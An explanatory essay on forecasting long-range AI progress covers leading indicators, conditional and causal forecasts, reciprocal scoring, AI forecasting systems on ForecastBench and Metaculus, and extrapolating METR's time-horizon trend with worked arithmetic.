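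Four months of argument hardly changed any forecaster's mind, even though participants were offered money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. They found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This fits their explanation, but also fits an honest belief that the danger is decades away. The lack of feedback will also be a problem for AI systems that make forecasts, even though the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that these systems have probably caught up with the best humans on questions that can be scored.

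The tournament's next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%, though only five specialists answered. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he has said so, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't, which would leave most of the groups' 2022 disagreement unresolved.

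## Forecasting questions that will not be settled for years

The 2022 tournament also asked about events as late as 2100. Anyone who needs a view of those events before then has to use a substitute for the actual outcome. People have tried watching for earlier events, asking what would follow if some condition held, scoring forecasters against one another, and studying decades-old forecasts that can now be checked.

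### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is an earlier, checkable event whose outcome should change belief in a later one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do most office work by 2035. As an indicator she chooses whether a large accounting firm will have handed most of its junior staff's work to AI by the end of 2028. She judges that this has an 80% chance of happening if the claim about 2035 is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 300 would be true, and the cases would divide like this:

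| | Claim true | Claim false | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator happens | 240 | 280 | 240 ÷ 520 = 46% |
| Indicator doesn't happen | 60 | 420 | 60 ÷ 480 = 12.5% |

Her belief should rise to 46% if the firm makes the change and fall to 12.5% if it doesn't. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how likely each result is (52% and 48%), is 30%. This equals her starting belief, as it must if she hasn't made a mistake.

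A good indicator also has to be reasonably uncertain. An event with a 1% chance if the claim is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false has a likelihood ratio of ten, but it will almost never happen, and its absence is almost no evidence against the claim. Checking for it would move her belief by about 0.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 17 for the accounting firm.

An indicator can widen a disagreement even when both sides agree on how likely it is if the claim is true (80%) and if it is false (40%). Suppose an optimist gives the claim 60% and a sceptic gives it 10%. If the indicator happens, the optimist moves to 75% and the sceptic to 18%, so the gap between them grows from 50 points to 57. If it doesn't happen, they move to 33% and 4%. Either result still helps a third person choose between them, because the optimist's estimates imply a 64% chance of the indicator and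 the sceptic's imply 44%.

Between May 2022 and October 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, most of them specialists, to find indicators of this kind for the risks of advanced AI. In its method, called "conditional trees", an expert names an event that would greatly change their estimate of the final outcome, then supposes it has happened and looks for the next such event. The researchers could then compare questions by how much the answers should change people's minds.

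In a related project, experts who were worried about AI worked with sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find the best questions that would resolve by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to narrow that gap by only about 1 percentage point. The sceptics' low starting point helps explain this, since somebody who starts at 0.12% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten should move only to 1.2%.

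The probabilities that people put into the arithmetic of indicators need testing, though the arithmetic itself does not. If the accounting firm had a 60% chance of making the change even when the claim was false, the reader's belief should rise only to 36%, not 46%. Nobody can check the 60% until many similar claims have been settled. For now, writing the numbers down is useful mainly because it stops people from deciding afterwards that an awkward result never mattered. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set their triggers in advance. They suggest that officials who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

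### Conditional forecasts and causes

Officials also want to know what their own choices would change. Sarma and colleagues think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts, since a forecast that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help a minister who wants to know whether a policy would reduce that to 10%. They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens.

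Reading a conditional forecast as a causal claim can be badly wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) gives the example of someone in 2025 asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer could be yes even if voting for Democrats doesn't harm the economy, because a bad economy could help the opposition win and then last another year.

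The same trap awaits anyone who asks about laws on AI. In this invented case, legislators are much likelier to pass a safety law after alarming incidents, and the law cuts the chance of a disaster by a quarter whether or not there have been any:

| | Alarming incidents (30% likely) | No alarming incidents (70% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster without the law | 20% | 2% |
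| Chance of disaster with the law | 15% | 1.5% |

A perfect forecaster would put the chance of disaster at 11% if the law passes and 5% if it doesn't. A legislator who took the difference as the law's effect would vote against it. Yet passing it in every case would lower the overall risk from 7.4% to about 5.6%. The conditional forecasts are accurate, but they mostly reflect that the law is more likely to pass when the risk is already high.

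The remedy is to make separate forecasts for worlds with and without incidents, and compare the law's effect within each. Real cases have many such background conditions. Ten conditions that can each be true or false give 1,024 combinations. Alexander says it would be crazy to ask people to forecast them all, though an AI system could do it at a somewhat higher cost. At least one company already tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works. The method also corrects only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

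### Predicting what other forecasters will say

No one can observe what would have happened under a law that didn't pass, and a question about 2100 will be settled too late to reward anyone who answered it well. Reciprocal scoring avoids both problems by having two skilled groups work separately and rewarding each forecaster for accurately predicting the other group's median. If the other group is careful and honest, the best way to predict its median is usually to work out the right answer.

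In a 2021 experiment, Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock found that people scored with reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as people scored on real outcomes. That is encouraging, but they could check accuracy only on questions that had been settled. The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, and nobody can yet say whether it helped there.

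The method rewards an error if both groups share it. Suppose everyone in the other group puts some event at 5%, and a forecaster who has studied it closely thinks 30%. She gets a perfect score for writing 5% and a worse one for writing what she believes. A group could converge on the wrong number, score extremely well and take its agreement as a sign of accuracy. This is most likely when all the forecasters have learned the same habits from the same history, like superforecasters who start from base rates.

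Forecasts about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. LEAP's experts forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario, out of three, best matched what had happened. Their average answer was 23%, which looked like a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and 77% something slower would also have answered 23%, while giving "rapid" almost no chance of being the majority's choice. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected.

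### Old forecasts that have come due

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to check how past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead turned out. Many such forecasts exist, but the main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them.

Some old forecasts were clear enough to grade. One from 1972 predicted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the true figure was about 370. But a 1964 forecast predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without specifying whether a program that could only play chess would count. Even precise forecasts could be difficult to check. One from 1967 predicted how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but researchers later found two sources with substantially different figures, one of which counted only people 15 and older.

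The people who made these forecasts rarely said how confident they were, and few of the studies allow a comparison with a simple method such as extending the trend. As far as the reviewer could tell, no one involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises later checked how accurate the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but it had several of the same problems.

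Philip Tetlock's research came closest to meeting the reviewer's standards. For *Expert Political Judgment*, he asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when the book appeared in 2005, hardly any forecasts longer than five years had come due. People often cite the book as showing that experts do no better than chance five years ahead. Open Philanthropy checked the figures and found that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than the reviewer had assumed. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, covered only the next one to six months.

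The 25-year forecast period has since ended, and Tetlock and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So expertise can improve forecasts even 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. Alexander calls the study the "lone bright spot" in research on long-term forecasts.

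The study's lesson for AI is limited because it covers "slow-motion variables", the term used in its title. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders in any given decade, so a forecaster who expects little change will usually do well. Forecasters who expected little change in AI between 2022 and 2026 did badly. A 25-year forecast of AI also has to account for an unknown number of inventions, each of which may change how quickly the next one arrives.

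### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster uses a language model to research a question and estimate a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes Alexander's trial of one from the company FutureSearch in July 2026. He asked for the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system ran three copies of itself to do the research and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. This took five minutes and cost $8. Its reasons were that there are more than 200 cold viruses, that 50 years of vaccine work had failed, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

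The three answers agree, which is reassuring, but they could all be wrong for the same reason, as can happen with reciprocal scoring. FutureSearch's system described halving colds as an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI does transform medicine before 2040, all three answers may be far too low.

On questions that can be settled quickly, these systems have caught up with very good human forecasters. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, generates some questions automatically from statistics such as share prices and economic data, and takes the rest from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. One from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites,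 which no AI had done before.

"Parity" here means that the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the AI systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41% of the time. For the leading systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a small real difference in either direction.

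The Hindustan Times reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, so hobbyist forecasters had underestimated AI's forecasting ability too.

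One cup doesn't settle who is better, because it has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, and the world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author is a skilled forecaster and works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a stricter comparison published on December 1, matched ten professional forecasters chosen by Metaculus against the ten best bots on the same questions. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. On Metaculus's scale, that means they gave the right answer about 0.3% more probability than the bots did, down from about 22% more in the second quarter of 2025. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

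The next few forecasting results could be a leading indicator. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what can be known. Alexander generally disagrees with them but calls this a great test. If the bots stop improving once they match the best humans, he would take more seriously the idea that other skills have a natural ceiling too. If the bots keep improving at their recent pace, they should be well ahead of the best humans by mid-2027.

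### Objections from Good Judgment

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, has disputed the claims about ForecastBench. It has an obvious interest in doing so, but most of its objections can be checked.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the superforecasters on ForecastBench last answered questions in 2024. They worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier experiments had shown that teams do better. The AI systems answer new questions, so the institute that runs ForecastBench has to estimate statistically how the superforecasters would have done on them. The institute admits that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

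Good Judgment also says that some of the "market" questions are really about data. The institute's examples included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Such questions require little of the judgement that a client facing a new political crisis would need.

Its most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and an earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave answers that correlated 0.994 with those prices. A system that just repeated the price would look like an excellent forecaster without working anything out. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared the entrants' scores with the prices they had seen. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions,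 442 had done worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

This undermines the claim that humans forecast better as much as the claim that machines do. It also matters a great deal for long-range questions, because very few of them have an active market whose price a forecaster could use. A system that gets much of its accuracy from market prices could lose that accuracy on a question about 2040.

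Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticises how the institute summarised a survey. In February 2026, the institute published the LEAP panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Superforecasters gave the earliest median, 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and the institute called them "the most bullish group" in its blog post. According to the full report, many panelists thought the milestone would mean little because the questions favoured systems that can search a lot of data. One panelist noted that if enough AI systems try, one of them will eventually beat the score by chance.

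The blog post mentioned that people debated the significance of the milestone, and a footnote said that the human scores came from 2024. But someone who read only the post would probably have taken the superforecasters' early date as praise for AI's judgement, when for many of them it was partly a criticism of the test. Good Judgment is right that leaving out the sentences changed the meaning. Even the "bullish" superforecasters seem to have predicted too late a date, since AI systems had probably caught up by July.

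### Testing conditional and causal forecasts in a game

None of these contests shows whether AI forecasters can answer conditional questions. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The researchers Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and are preparing a better test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, Cassi responded that it was pretty confident in its conditional forecasts and was already selling them to institutions. Those sales show demand for the forecasts, but the customers usually can't check them either.

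Causal questions are harder to test, because history happens only once. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight. They let the computer play 11 games up to turn 60 and write a report on each, with about 300 lines of tables and a series of maps. The forecaster sees only the report and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilization called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers then run the rest of the game and score the answers immediately.

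The design can separate the two things that the safety-law example mixed together:

- **Conditional:** Across many games, how do civilizations that become republics fare? They may do well partly because the stronger ones are more likely to become republics in the first place.
- **Causal:** The researchers copy a saved game, turn one civilization into a republic, change nothing else and play on. They then score the forecaster on what happens in the altered game.

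Lee and colleagues have so far tried two such changes, the switch to a republic and a gift of 500 gold. All nine models scored slightly above zero both times on the researchers' measure of how well models adjusted to the change, with gains of 0.01 to 0.06. The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations and haven't yet released the conditional part. They play each version of the game only once, so chance can still make a good forecast look bad. They suggest replaying each version many times with different random numbers to show how often each result occurs.

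Even on the ordinary Freeciv questions, the models forecast distant turns less accurately than near ones. Their average Brier score across the nine models was 0.205 for turn 90, 0.287 for turn 210 and 0.264 for turn 270. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at both later turns. The models had read the reports correctly, since they made almost no mistakes about turn 60 itself.

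They were also overconfident. In one analysis, a model gave a low estimate of each civilization's treasury, with a 10% chance that the true value would be lower. On the most distant questions, the true value was lower about half the time.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real forecasts. The computer's players follow fixed rules, which real governments don't, and the models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and o3, are now well behind the best. The game may also just be hard to predict, since ten people who tried 24 of the questions did little better than they would have by spreading their guesses evenly. Alexander hopes only that the *differences* between a system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in the world.

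Another way to test long-range forecasts is to train a model only on old text and have it predict later events. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model only on text from before 1931. They then measured its surprisal, meaning how improbable it rated the text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This isn't yet a test of forecasting, because the vocabulary of the space age would raise surprisal even if the model had assigned a high probability to people reaching the Moon. But a larger model of this kind could give probabilities for events decades after its training text ends, and researchers could score them the same day.

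### AI forecasts about AI

Skilled forecasters have the worst record on the questions that readers of AI forecasts most want help with. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one of those problems, Navier-Stokes, in September.

If an event given a 5% chance happens, that alone doesn't discredit the forecaster, since about one in 20 such events should happen, but it would count in favour of a rival who had said 25%. Reciprocal scoring would have made matters worse by giving full marks in July to everyone who said 5% and a lower score to the rival.

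Some of the researchers Alexander consulted think forecasting AI poses no special problem, and would count the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large error that may not recur. Others suspect that the usual method, adjusting a base rate, is wrong for AI, and that a theory about what more computing power will do works better. If they are right, AI systems that make forecasts probably make the same mistake, since their makers built them to be good at the usual method. Metaculus, for example, reminds its bots in their standard instructions that good forecasters favour the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time".

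Alexander asked what would happen if a user told an AI forecaster to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress. The researchers said that it would raise its estimates on every question about AI without working out what those views implied. A conditional question, such as whether a policy would help if superintelligence arrived by 2030, might work better than that instruction, but it relies on the skill that nobody has yet measured properly.

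Alexander's own behaviour shows how hard it is to know when to trust an AI forecaster. He asked two of them how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI down, enforced by monitoring data centres. People who share his concerns have put a great deal of money and effort into that goal. The systems gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that the question was probably outside what they were good at, and admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject them the first time they challenged his view of the world.

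He has a reasonable case, because the treaty would be unprecedented and partly depends on how fast AI improves. But anyone could use the same excuse to dismiss almost any forecast about AI they disliked. It is fairer to decide how much weight the answer will get before asking the question. When a question resolves within a few months and has plenty of data behind it, an AI forecaster now deserves about as much weight as a good human one. On the treaty, it would be sensible to start at 1% or 2% and move away from that only for stated reasons, such as a specific step by the two governments that the system had missed.

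## Extending a measured trend

Many AI forecasters prefer to start from a measurement instead of a base rate. They track one quantity for several years, draw a line through the results and assume the line will continue. The quantity they use most is METR's time horizon, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) called the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Extending the line is easier than knowing what it measures and why it has been rising.

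### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on each task, typically about four software engineers, who earn extra for speed or success. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, people failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running past an eight-hour limit. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, so that one slow attempt doesn't dominate. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

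Each model then attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. How long the model takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve to the results, in which *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to match the data:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 50% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, and 25 minutes for 80% success. If every doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, these figures imply a cut of about 43% per doubling. GPT-5 should therefore complete about 64% of tasks that take a person 68 minutes, and 36% of tasks that take four and a half hours.

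To find the doubling time, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling covers the same distance, and fits a straight line. For example, GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings, in about 72 months, so each doubling took 6.8 months on average. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method didn't create the steady growth.

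### From a line to a date

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled about every seven months. If that trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

The trend then sped up. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period but 131 days from 2023 onwards. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months in November 2026. It also found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, whereas extending the March 2025 trend would have predicted six or seven hours by then.

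The time needed to reach a longer horizon is:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Dividing by 27 gives 6.2, which is 2.6 doublings. The table applies the same sum to other targets:

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
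| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |

AI would be able to do month-long tasks around September 2027 at the recent pace and in about May 2028 at the old one. For tasks that take a working year, the two dates are 21 months apart, because an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date further with every doubling.

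Choosing a doubling time is partly a matter of judgement. Task length grew from 50 minutes in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. That is five doublings in about 21 months, or one every 4.2 months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6. At the 4.2-month rate, month-long tasks are 11 months away.

A single new model is a poor reason to change the estimate. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March her guess looked too low, but the wide error bars were one reason not to revise it at once. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely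 noisy". In November METR reported 27 hours, only slightly above Cotra's original guess, though on harder tasks.

### What later data did to the early objections

In May 2025 Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised METR's tasks but argued that the time a task takes people is an arbitrary measure of its difficulty. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen took years over "Hallelujah", so they asked where songwriting should go on the graph. They also suspected that GPT-4's four-minute horizon depended on which tasks METR had picked, because somebody could probably assemble one set of tasks averaging 30 seconds and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right.

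Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data on 26 models to test whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for models. Overall, human time was a good guide to difficulty. But difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Marcus and Davis were therefore largely right about GPT-4, whose four-minute horizon fell within that range. Their objection is weaker for the models of 2026, whose horizons are far beyond it.

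A broader version of the objection still holds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which every step is an equal improvement, as every degree Celsius is an equal increase in temperature. Going from 1 hour to 2 may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from 100 hours to 200. We can safely say that the hours are growing exponentially, but not that intelligence or usefulness is.

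Marcus and Davis also objected to the 50% success rate, arguing that it would be absurd to say a model can do everything a person can do in 1.7 hours when it fails half the time. METR's 2025 paper found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter. If both horizons grow at the same rate, a reader who insists on 80% has to wait another 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace. On GPT-5's curve, the 99% horizon is about 280 times shorter than the 50% one. The same ratio would reduce a 27-hour horizon to under six minutes and add more than two years to the wait. That ratio is rough because few tasks help measure a failure rate as low as 1%.

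Reliability matters less when answers are easy to check. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds half the time can make four attempts and, if they are independent, has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. This kind of retrying doesn't work for a letter to a client or a change to a live payment system.

In *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, also from May 2025, Steve Newman wrote that many readers took the graph as confirmation that AGI was coming within five years. He thought it gave no such date and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. That last point depended on the seven-month doubling time, so the later acceleration has weakened it. His main point, that the graph gives no date for AGI, has held up better. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on a 16-point scale, with points for features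 such as unclear goals. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

A newer problem is that METR has been running out of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that most of the 2025 results depended on tasks of one to four hours, and there were only 14 of these. By spring 2026 the shortage was in longer tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, when only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long many of them would take people, so the results at the top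 of the graph now depend more on judgement than those at the bottom.

### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Most people want to know what AI can do in a job, but METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that METR itself has listed. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes several of these differences: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences.

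METR's November update included some tasks without these advantages. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has yet measured it for long enough to draw a trend line like the one for software.

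The most direct evidence on ordinary work comes from Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so having them check themselves wouldn't fix the problem.

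Epoch AI is one employer with demanding standards, and another might pay for work that is 82% as good. But those standards don't easily explain the 17-point gap between the two models. If models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ that much at work, a forecast of a benchmark score leaves out much of what an employer would need to know.

The study covers only one moment, so it can't show how quickly the gap is closing. Repeated tests on freelance work are better for that. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported in July 2026 that the best agent completed 16% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. People still have to judge the results, partly because a model's output can hide a failure. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an architecture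 project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude and malformed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's own records to estimate that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. But the horizon more than doubled in those seven months, since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March. Fitting METR's kind of curve to these four success rates gives a doubling time of three to five months.

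Naam draws a gloomier conclusion from the same company's data by requiring 80% success. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the gap at 50% success, but not at 80%. Agents at these companies seem to be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones.

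Cost also matters. In July METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce equal improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models had expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300. Above those budgets, people achieved more for the same money, even though a computer could check every result.

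### Why benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line

A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose each new model doubles the odds of getting a question right. If the first model scores 2%, later ones will score 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The improvement is the same every time, but the first step adds 2 points, the step from 40% adds 17, and the last adds 7.

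Forecasters who think in percentage points will underestimate progress when scores are low and overestimate it when they are high. The AI Digest respondents fit this pattern, since the only benchmark they overestimated was SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score. AI 2027 forecast that the same score would rise from 72% to 85% within a few months. That 13-point gain required the odds of success to more than double. Faulty questions can slow progress further as scores approach 100%. If 5% of the answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%.

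The remedy is to extend the odds instead of the score. For the freelance projects, 2.5% is odds of 1 to 39 and 16% is odds of about 1 to 5, an increase of 7.4 times in eight months. Here is what three methods predict for the following eight months:

| Method | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| Add the same number of points | 29.5% |
| Multiply the odds by the same amount | 59% |
| Multiply the score by the same amount | 102% |

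The first answer is right only if progress slows sharply, and the last is impossible. The middle one is the best default, but it rests on only two measurements, so the true figure could easily be 40% or 75%.

### When a forecast hinges on one input

More elaborate models are designed to predict the date of AGI from its causes. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated, by comparison with the human brain, how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. It then projected how much computation companies would be able to buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount they needed. Its median estimate for the date of AGI was 2050.

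Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be far too low. She had only one study to work from, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for AI in general, with a halving every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months.

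The assumed rate of algorithmic progress can change a forecast by years, as an invented example shows. Suppose a milestone needs a million times more effective computation than is available today, which is about 20 doublings, and companies double the computation they buy every year. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, they add 0.4 doublings a year, and the milestone is about 14 years away. If they halve it every eight months, they add 1.5 doublings a year, and the milestone is eight years away.

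Such a model can still be unsound after one number is corrected. A modeller who chooses many uncertain inputs can unintentionally settle on a combination that gives a respectable-looking date, so a different figure for algorithms might have led to different choices for the other inputs. The brain estimate is also flexible. Hans Moravec, who pioneered this approach, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. A useful test is to vary each input across its plausible range and see which one changes the date most.

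The AI Futures Model of December 2025 bases its forecast on METR's graph rather than on a comparison with the brain. It extends the time-horizon trend to the level at which AI could do all of a company's coding, which the user has to guess. It then estimates how long AI would need to acquire "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI systems could improve themselves after that. Growth in chips, staff and money may slow, which would slow the trend, while AI's contribution to research would speed it up.

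The model also lets the trend grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.6 ÷ 0.1, or 36 months. If every doubling took 3.6 months, there would be only ten in that time.

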